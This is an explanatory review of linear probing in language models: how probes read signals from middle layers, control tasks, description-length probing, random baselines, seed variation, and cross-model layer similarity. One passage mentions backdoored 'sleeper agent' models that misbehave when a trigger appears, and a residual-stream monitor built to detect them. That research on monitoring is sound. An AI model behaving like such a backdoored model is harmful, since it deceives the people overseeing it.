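# Whether signals in the middle layers of language models can be recovered across architectures and random seeds

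## What does it mean to read a signal from a model's middle layers?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, and researchers can record the numbers each layer produces. Probing means training a small, separate classifier on those numbers to predict some fact, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to guess wrong. This fact is the signal, and if the classifier predicts it well on examples it wasn't trained on, the numbers carry information about it. Early probing studies, from about 2015, dealt mostly with grammar and word meaning. Newer work also uses probes to monitor models for errors or deception, so it matters in practice whether a signal found in one model is also present in another.

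### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The number of entries in that vector is the model's width, written d. In Pythia, a family of openly released models, the width is 512 in one of the smaller models and 5,120 in the largest.

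The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, mixes what it finds there in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's own vector. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately and adds its result too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole step for layer ℓ as

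h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so the vector after any layer is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token.

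An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Most of the probes discussed here use the residual stream at some layer. The middle layers run from roughly a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model, so about layers 6 to 18 of a 24-layer model.

### A linear probe, worked by hand

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool under that name. The researcher runs a finished model over some text, records the activations at one layer, attaches a label to each, and fits a classifier to predict the label. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes

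score = w·h + b

which means: multiply each entry of the activation h by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant b. The weight vector w is the probe's direction. Seen as a line through the space of activations, it is the line along which the score rises fastest. The probe is tiny next to the model. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, uses probes with d + 1 adjustable numbers, which comes to 1,025 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

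Take an invented model of width 2 and six tokens. After tokens A, B and C the model guessed the next token correctly, and after D, E and F it guessed wrong. (Ignore the last three columns for now.)

| Token | Guess | Activation, model 1 | Score, w = (1, −1), b = −1 | Activation, model 2 | Score, same probe | Score, new probe, w = (1, 1), b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | (1, 2) | −2 | (−2, 1) | −4 | −2 |
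| B | right | (3, 4) | −2 | (−4, 3) | −8 | −2 |
| C | right | (2, 2) | −1 | (−2, 2) | −5 | −1 |
| D | wrong | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | −3 | 1 |
| E | wrong | (4, 2) | 1 | (−2, 4) | −7 | 1 |
| F | wrong | (5, 3) | 1 | (−3, 5) | −9 | 1 |

The first entry of the activation minus the second, minus 1, is negative for every correct guess and positive for every error. So the signal "the model is about to be wrong" is linearly readable in model 1, at least on these six points. Neither entry alone separates the correct guesses from the errors. Token B has a larger first entry than token D, although the model was right on B and wrong on D.

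Real probes have hundreds or thousands of weights and can fit chance patterns in their training sample, so a good score is weak evidence without controls. According to Barez and colleagues, a bad score also doesn't show that the information is absent, since a model may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. Some models, for instance, represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

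### Three meanings of "recoverable"

Model 2 in the table is model 1 with every activation rotated by ninety degrees. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged (they set aside normalisation steps). The two models could therefore give identical outputs on every text. Yet the probe fitted to model 1 gives all six tokens in model 2 a negative score and so misses every error, while a probe fitted to model 2 separates the errors from the other tokens perfectly.

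"The signal is recoverable" can thus mean three things:

- A fresh probe, trained on the same frozen model, finds the signal again.
- A fresh probe, trained on a different model, finds the signal there.
- One probe, trained on one model and carried over unchanged, works on another.

These claims differ in strength. If a probe trained on one model works on another, suitable weights exist for the second model, so a new probe trained there with enough data should do about as well. But a new probe can succeed where a carried-over one fails, as the table shows. Often the old probe can't even be applied, because the models have different widths. A direction from a model of width 1,024 can't be multiplied with an activation of length 2,048 unless someone first builds a map between the two spaces. Below, "recoverable" on its own means that a newly trained probe reads the signal better than stated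 controls on a named model, and "transfer" means carrying a probe over from one model to another.

Finding a signal in one model also doesn't show that it exists in another. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear readability is testable only once it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. Under their definition, a feature is linearly readable if some set of weights and a constant keep the average error on that dataset below a chosen tolerance. The test must be repeated for each new model. Much of the confusion about whether signals are "universal" comes from leaving one of the four specifications unstated.

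### What differs between two models

Researchers often compare models "of the same size", meaning models with the same number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such models can still differ in architecture, configuration and training recipe. Architecture is the general design, meaning whether the model is a transformer or something else and which variants of attention and MLP it contains. Configuration is the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the width within that design. The training recipe covers the data, the tokenizer that splits the text, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and any later tuning. Carmichael uses "architecture" in the title for what is mostly configuration by this definition.

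Models with similar parameter counts can have very different shapes. In a standard layer of width d, the four attention matrices have about 4d² parameters and the two MLP matrices about 8d², so a model with L layers has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters besides its embeddings. Sixteen layers of width 2,048 give about 0.8 billion, as do 64 layers of width 1,024. The number of heads doesn't affect the count, because adding heads at a fixed width makes each head narrower. Pythia's 1.4B model is only modestly larger than its 1B model and has the same width, but it has 24 layers instead of 16 and 16 heads instead of 8.

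Models with the same configuration can also be trained differently. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, but different companies trained them in different ways. If a probe finds a signal in one and not in the other, their shared configuration cannot explain the difference, and many other explanations remain possible. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raised this problem for the whole field, arguing that probing results support conclusions about particular trained models and not about architectures in general, because models tend to come with different training data. Belinkov wanted comparisons of different architectures trained on the same data. Pythia comes close to this for configurations, since its developers used the same text, tokenizer and type of optimizer for every model size.

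### Which seed?

Training also involves chance, and a random seed is a number that fixes the random choices so that a run can be repeated. A report that a result "holds across seeds" may refer to any of several seeds. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists data splits, data order and initial weights as separate sources of variation. In probing, these sources apply to both the model and the probe, since both are trained.

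The probe seed sets the probe's starting weights and leaves the language model and its activations unchanged. Carmichael measures its effect by training several probes on the same activations and averaging the rank correlation between their scores, which typically exceeds 0.9. This is reassuring about the fitting procedure but expected, because fitting a linear probe with the usual loss is a convex problem, which has a single lowest error level that every starting point leads towards. High agreement does not show that the probes have found the signal. In Llama 3.2 3B, agreement reached 0.998 although the probes recovered hardly any of the signal Carmichael was looking for.

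The data-split seed determines which texts go into the probe's training set and which go into its test set. Changing it does not change the language model. If the score changes a lot from one seed to another, the probe has probably picked up peculiarities of its sample.

The pretraining seed belongs to the language model itself, so changing it means training the model again from the start. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this 45 times, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run kept the original Pythia models' code, settings and training text but changed the initial weights and the contents of the training batches. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order.

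Stability under one of these seeds does not imply stability under the others. Running seven probe seeds on one model measures a single trained network seven times, and more probes would not show what a second training run would have produced. Conversely, a signal could reappear in every retrained model while a probe fitted to a few hundred examples still gave erratic scores in each. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from single training runs "may be misleading or incomplete", but most probing results rest on them because training a large model twice is expensive.

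### Readable is not the same as used

Belinkov stresses that a probe is trained only after the model it reads is finished. A successful probe therefore shows a correlation between activations and labels, but not whether the model uses the information, which can only be tested by intervening on the model.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%.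 Deleting fine-grained parts of speech cut it from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so the amount deleted explains only part of that drop. Across six properties, how well a probe could read a property had no clear relation to how much deleting it reduced word-prediction accuracy.

The experiment covered only one point in the model, and the paper suggests that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier point. A similar caution applies to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), which studied two-layer models trained to close nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was. Deleting that information had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. But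 further interventions suggested that the attention step itself draws on the nesting information, so it would be too strong to call that information unused.

Larger models show the gap as well. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B into thousands of component features. They ranked the features by how closely they line up with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features near the top of both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing features near the top of only the probe list flipped 6%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models trained to count objects, where swapping some middle-layer activations changed the answer although probes could recover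 little about the count from them.

A signal can therefore be equally readable in two models that differ in how much they use it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations such as which category a thing belongs to were linearly readable in all four models tested, but that in Qwen3 14B the directions found often gave only weak control over the words the model produced.

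A monitor only needs to be able to read the information that something is wrong, even if the model doesn't use that information. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was a single direction in the residual stream, built from generic question-and-answer pairs that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. It separated triggered from ordinary prompts with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance.

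A monitor needs a signal to read. Carmichael argues that if training has left nothing readable beyond what the output already shows, no choice of probe can make up for it. A developer who replaces one 7-billion-parameter model with another therefore has to find out first whether a new probe can read the signal in the replacement, and then whether the old probe still works.

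## How can a real signal be told from an artefact of the probe?

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the language model has learned. The simplest is overfitting. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a language model using 100 labelled prompts about conflicting values, and each activation had 8,192 entries. With far more weights than examples, a probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not a signal exists. The usual protection is to score the probe only on examples it wasn't trained on, then repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels to see what score it gets by chance. The study ran 200 of these shuffles per layer.

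A high probe score on held-out text isn't enough to show that the language model learned the signal in training. The same words appear in the probe's training and test text, so the probe can learn one label per word and do well on both. An untrained network also preserves a good deal of information about its input, which a probe can read.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for memorised words. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" draws the adverb tag, "dog" counts as an adverb in every sentence. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering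 its tag. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The model was ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of attention. In the second task in the table, the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe, but for pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
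|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the large MLP did about equally well on real parts of speech, but the MLP also learned nearly all the random tags. The linear probe learned 71% of them, so linear probes can memorise too. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but the most popular remedy at the time, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not.

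Selectivity also changes how layers compare. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, while an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 96.3%. By accuracy, the second layer is hardly better than the untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from lower layers and that probes there rely on it. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

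Designing a random-label control requires guessing what the probe might memorise. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to measure how well linear probes could read linguistic properties in Pythia 410M and 1B. For statistics of word sequences, they assigned random labels to pairs and triples of words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Early positions succeeded more often, so the probes could use position as a shortcut. The control accounted for this by shuffling labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen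 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Sometimes no suitable control exists. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks don't apply to its probes because no word occurs in both the training and test sets. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. A probe for correctness could plausibly learn which words are hard to continue, and a word-level control would expose this. The probe could also repeat the confidence already visible in the model's output, which would take a separate control to detect.

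### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 1/2 and about 0.19 bits at p = 7/8. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the bits it takes to get him one.

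The online code does this in blocks. Alice sends the first few labels without any help, and both sides train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. Here is an invented case with sixteen labels, each "right" or "wrong":

| Labels sent | Strong regularity: p for each correct label | Bits | Weak regularity: p for each correct label | Bits |
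|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1/2 (no probe yet) | 4.0 | 1/2 (no probe yet) | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 7/8 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 15/16 | 0.7 | 3/4 | 3.3 |
| Total | | 5.5 | | 11.3 |

Without a probe, sending the labels would take 16 bits. Two probes trained on all sixteen might be equally accurate on new text, but their codelengths differ by a factor of two because the strong regularity shows up after four examples and the weak one only after eight. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights directly, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The two codes gave similar results.

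In a test on ELMo's parts of speech, an MLP probe on the word vectors below the first layer was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The online code lengths still differed, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first layer they were 515 and 96. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, it kept 55 and 35 hidden units for real tags but 272 and 260 for random ones.

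Changing the probe seed reversed the accuracy ranking of two layers. With one seed, the first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%; with another, they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. An MLP probe, unlike a linear one, can reach a different solution depending on its initial weights. Margins this small don't justify a ranking. Codelength separated the layers clearly, at about 96 and 115 kilobits, and kept them in the same order over five seeds. To test the effect of pretraining seeds, researchers have to run codelength probes on repeated pretraining runs of the language model.

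### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

To show that training created the signal, a researcher needs to compare the model with the same architecture without the training, because neither control tasks nor codelength alone can show this. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe still identified the part of speech correctly for 95.7% of words, compared with 97.8% in the trained model. The gap in codelength was larger, with 294 kilobits for the randomized model and 192 for the trained one.

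*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted emotions, because they had deliberately left out a correction for running many tests at once. The proposed test trains the same kind of probe on B randomised copies of the network and computes

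p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomisations:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Linear probes judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks, although the later layers were trending upwards.
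- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers stayed above the randomised networks.
- **Places in Pythia 160M.** Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. This time the randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone already explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers improved slightly on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was well beyond chance.

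The BERT layers that failed the test may still encode sentiment or grammar, because the test measures only what the trained model adds. According to the paper, much of the part-of-speech information is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The test also has limited resolution. A strict correction for testing twelve layers would require p below about 0.004, and 100 randomisations can't produce a value that low.

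What a random baseline tests depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising all of them tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings, as in the Pythia test, shows what the later layers contribute. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the word embeddings along with the probe, so its random baseline also trains them, while keeping the other layers random and frozen. Otherwise the extra training could account for the gap between the model and the baseline. Random rotations of the activations, which the salmon paper also lists as a possible baseline, would be a poor choice for a newly fitted linear probe because the probe can rotate its weights to match.

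A randomised network differs from a trained one in many ways at once, so the gap between their scores doesn't show what training changed. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) copied one trained property at a time onto random weights in image networks, then measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Copying the directions a layer's weights respond to improved reconstruction in 11 of 13 models, while copying only the strengths of those responses tended to worsen it. The gap between trained and random layers also varied across architectures, so a comparison of two language models needs a random baseline for each.

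### Should the probe be simple or powerful?

Selectivity and codelength both penalise a probe that needs a lot of capacity. A large network may compute the signal itself, whereas if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to find the signal, the model has presumably computed most of it already.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite choice. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, meaning how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts, makes their point easy to see:

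probe's average loss = uncertainty in the labels − information in the activations + the probe's own error

A weak probe makes large errors of its own, so it underestimates how much information is present. On this view, one should always use the best probe available. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. They argue that a probe shouldn't be penalised for memorising words, since that is part of knowing a language. They also say that control tasks remove ambiguity, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag in a control task.

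They accept that, under their definition, BERT's activations in principle contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because two different sentences almost never produce identical activations. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT. The same reasoning applies to any network that keeps its inputs distinct, trained or not, so "recoverable across architectures" would be true of almost everything and uninteresting. They conclude that researchers should work out how to define ease of extraction. They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. With large probes, BERT yielded more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and more about grammatical relations in all eleven, by at most 12%.

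Insisting on simple probes can also give absurd results. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pareto Probing* that if only the simplest probes count, the best representation is a vector of zeros with a single one marking which word it is. This is because a word's identity usually determines its part of speech, and this vector makes the identity as easy as possible to extract. They recommend reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity and using harder tasks such as parsing whole sentences, where BERT and its relatives were far ahead of fixed word vectors. They add that using description length doesn't solve the problem, because the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depends on assumptions the researcher chooses. The online code avoids encoding the weights, but its result still depends on the chosen probe and how it learns.

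Simple probes have missed a lot in some recent cases. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final multiple-choice answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations during its reasoning. The best linear probe reached 31.85%, slightly above chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 87.98%. The same attention probe trained on random labels stayed at chance, so the probe probably wasn't solving the questions itself. Some of its advantage over the linear probe may come from combining many tokens rather than from reading a more complicated pattern at any one of them. Lee and colleagues describe a clearer case of curvature, in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

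This problem also affects comparisons between models. If a signal is linear in one model and curved in another, a linear probe will miss it in the second. A powerful probe would find it in both and hide a difference that matters to anyone who wants a monitor that needs little compute. Running both kinds of probe, each with its own control, seems better than choosing one. When Spiridonov and colleagues moved from a linear decoder to the widest one in image networks, the sign of the trained-versus-random difference stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases. Belinkov mentions language studies with similarly stable rankings, but also notes that rankings can flip when they are based on selectivity instead of accuracy. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) suggests allowing nonlinear probes only from families that remain stable under a change of the network's internal coordinates, such as a rotation.

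### Does a good linear probe show a linear representation?

Even a well-controlled linear probe does not settle how a model arranges its information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, October 2026), a study of image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector), distinguishes two possibilities. The probed facts might account for most of the variation in the activations, or they might be one faint readout among thousands inside a large curved structure that mostly reflects other things. A linear probe can succeed in either case, since a weighted sum of enough random features can reproduce almost any smooth target.

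They propose three further tests. Reverse predictivity predicts the activations from the probed facts and measures the share of the activations' variance explained. Spectral concentration checks whether the directions along which activations vary most are linear functions of those facts. The last test fits a probe under one condition and applies it under another, such as a different drawing style. High scores don't prove that the probed facts dominate the representation, though low scores are evidence against it.

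A simulation shows why the extra tests are useful. The researchers encoded two numbers using 256 random wave functions and passed the result through a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly even with random weights, but reverse predictivity was only about 0.2. At a width of 1,024, a forward probe scored 1.000 on networks trained to report the numbers, both with and without a penalty on large weights. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it.

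Real encoders fell in between. On computer-drawn scenes, a linear probe on the image model DINOv3 explained 88% of the variance in objects' positions. The same figure for a random version of the network was 33%, or 66% with a better-tuned probe. In reverse, the positions explained 18% of the variance in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the random network's. When the drawing style changed, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network. Training had therefore added structure that partly carried over to the new style, though the positions were far from dominating the representation. Larger DINOv3 models were easier to probe, but the positions explained a smaller share of their variance. On two standard image benchmarks, however, the trained encoder was easier to probe than its random version but had lower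 reverse predictivity.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence for a linear representation. Rich random features can also give a high score, so accuracy isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which can make a linear probe fail even when every feature is linear. Their definition is stricter than a monitor needs, since a faint signal may still be perfectly readable. But structure that a monitor's probe ignores could change its readings on unfamiliar inputs.

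They tested only image encoders. They propose extending the tests to language models, which would first require someone to specify the set of facts to test. A single yes-or-no signal such as correctness would score low on reverse predictivity almost by definition, because one fact can't explain more of the variance in a model's activations than the direction along which they vary most. Each model's score would therefore have to be compared with that model's own upper limit.

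## Why the middle layers, and is the best depth the same in every model?

A researcher with a sound probe and good controls still has to choose which layer to read. Many experiments have found better results in earlier layers, often near the middle, than in the last layer, even though the model computes its output from the last layer and applications that turn text into vectors often use it by default. The best depth varies with the model, the property and details of the measurement, so a layer that works in one model is only a first guess for another.

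### The last layer is rarely the best

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared every layer of several kinds of model. Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT are transformers. Of these, only BERT uses the text on both sides of a word. Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead updates a running state at every token.

The researchers took one vector per text from each layer and scored it on 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark. The tasks were classifying texts, for example as toxic or harmless (10), comparing the meanings of two sentences (9), grouping texts by topic (6), ranking candidate texts (4), and deciding whether two texts match (3). On nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for Mamba and BERT as well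 as for Pythia, so neither attention nor left-to-right prediction is necessary for the effect.

Most tasks in this benchmark compare the vectors directly, though, and only the classification tasks fit a probe to them. If a few large entries dominate the distances between last-layer vectors, the last layer will do badly on the comparison tasks even when a probe could read everything it needs from that layer.

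Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used linear probes to predict 58 properties of English words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant a word is. Most of the properties came from psychological studies. They tested five encoders (models like BERT) and five decoders (models that predict the next token), and subtracted the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels from each probe's score. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model. In the decoders, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the model.

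In the encoders that share was 7%, but it rose to 30% when the researchers used raw scores instead of subtracting the scores for shuffled labels. The score is R², the fraction of variation explained, and it was always negative for shuffled labels because a probe fitted to noise does worse than guessing the average. Subtracting a negative number raises the result, most of all in the layers where the shuffled probe does worst. A layer can therefore have the highest selectivity without having the best predictions of the real labels. The encoders were also less than a twentieth the size of the decoders, so the difference between the two groups may not be due to architecture.

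### Why the middle might be better

The usual explanation is that the middle layers have taken in context but haven't yet specialised in predicting the next token. In the first layers, a token's vector mostly reflects the token itself, because attention has only begun to bring in the surrounding words. The last layer's vector feeds the matrix that scores the next token, and training doesn't directly favour keeping information there that doesn't help with those scores. Skean and colleagues describe the middle layers as striking a balance between keeping information and discarding noise, and they looked for signs of this balance in the geometry of the activations.

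One of their measures is prompt entropy. Take the activations of all N tokens in a prompt at one layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix Z. Then K = ZZᵀ is the table of dot products between every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … measure how much of the activations' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

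prompt entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This is the version the paper mostly uses, from a family of related formulas. With four tokens whose vectors all have length 1, the possibilities include:

| The four vectors | Eigenvalues | Prompt entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 4 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs, at right angles to each other | 2, 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| All at right angles | 1, 1, 1, 1 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |

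Low entropy means the vectors lie along few directions, which the paper calls compression. One unusually long vector also lowers the entropy. If the fourth vector in the last row had length 30, the entropy would fall from 1.39 to about 0.03, even though the other three tokens would be as distinct as before. Rescaling the vectors to equal length first avoids this.

In Pythia 410M, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. The dip is deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. It develops during training, while the earliest layers settle quickly and then change little. BERT's entropy stays high across its layers. The paper is inconsistent about Mamba. The main text describes its curves as flatter than Pythia's, but one figure caption groups it with Pythia as changing markedly across layers.

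Other measures test invariance, meaning how little a vector changes when the text changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The researchers made two damaged copies of each prompt by splitting words and adding typing errors. They checked whether the two copies' vectors were closer to each other than to the vectors of other prompts. Across the layers of Pythia 410M, both the invariance and the compression measures were strongly related to task scores. This evidence is limited because a 24-layer model gives only about two dozen data points, and neighbouring layers are similar since each layer adds to the previous one's output. In BERT, different measures were most strongly related to task scores.

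Skean and colleagues attribute the mid-layer compression to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the pieces before it. They support this with five image models. Four were most accurate at their last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts image patches in order, much as a language model predicts words, and it had both the entropy dip and the mid-layer peak in accuracy. But autoregressive training doesn't explain BERT, which isn't autoregressive and shows little compression, yet whose middle layers still perform better than its last. Specialisation of the last layer would explain BERT, but not BEiT, an image model that learns by filling in hidden patches and was most accurate at its last layer.

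### Layers at similar relative depths

If the middle layers do similar work in different models, their activations should organise texts in similar ways. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this on 24 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, including one state-space model, Falcon Mamba 7B.

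They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. For each text they listed the ten others with the most similar activations, measured by the angle between the vectors. The similarity of layer i in model A to layer j in model B is then

similarity = average over texts of (number of neighbours on both lists) / 10

Random lists would score about 0.005. The measure works for models of different widths. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the score, so two models that differ only by a rotation would score a perfect 1.

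For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but Llama's own layers 10 and 30 shared none. In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other combinations. To test this, the researchers cut each table of similarities into blocks and shuffled them, which keeps the resemblance between adjacent layers but destroys any larger pattern. The highest p-value for any pair was about 0.005, or 0.015 with larger blocks.

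The correspondence is only roughly proportional. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so the first match in the example pairs a layer 31% of the way through with one at 48%. The early layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, match those of Mistral 7B, which has 32, almost one to one, but a long run of middle layers in the larger model corresponds to a much shorter run in the smaller one.

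Wolfram and Schein suggest, without claiming to know, that every model, whatever its size, has to parse its input first and choose a next token at the end, while the more abstract work in between can take up more or fewer layers. That would explain why layers within one model differ and why layers at similar depths match across models.

The match also depends on the text. Given strings of random characters, the early and late layers of all the models mostly grouped them by their last few characters. The middle layers of different models no longer resembled each other, and the pattern of matching depths disappeared.

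This makes a similar relative depth a reasonable place to start probing a new model, but it doesn't guarantee that the signal will be there. Neighbour lists depend on whatever dominates the angles between activations. In the ice-climbing example, many of the shared neighbours at the earlier depth ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. A faint signal such as correctness could be present in one model and missing from the other, and the lists would hardly change. Shared neighbours also don't mean that a probe will transfer, because the measure ignores rotations.

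### Different properties peak at different depths

Even one model may not have a single best depth. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech first, then sentence structure, names, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT, but the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) also considered token position and random seeds, found regularities stronger than those linked to depth, and questioned whether depth is the right way to explain how BERT works.

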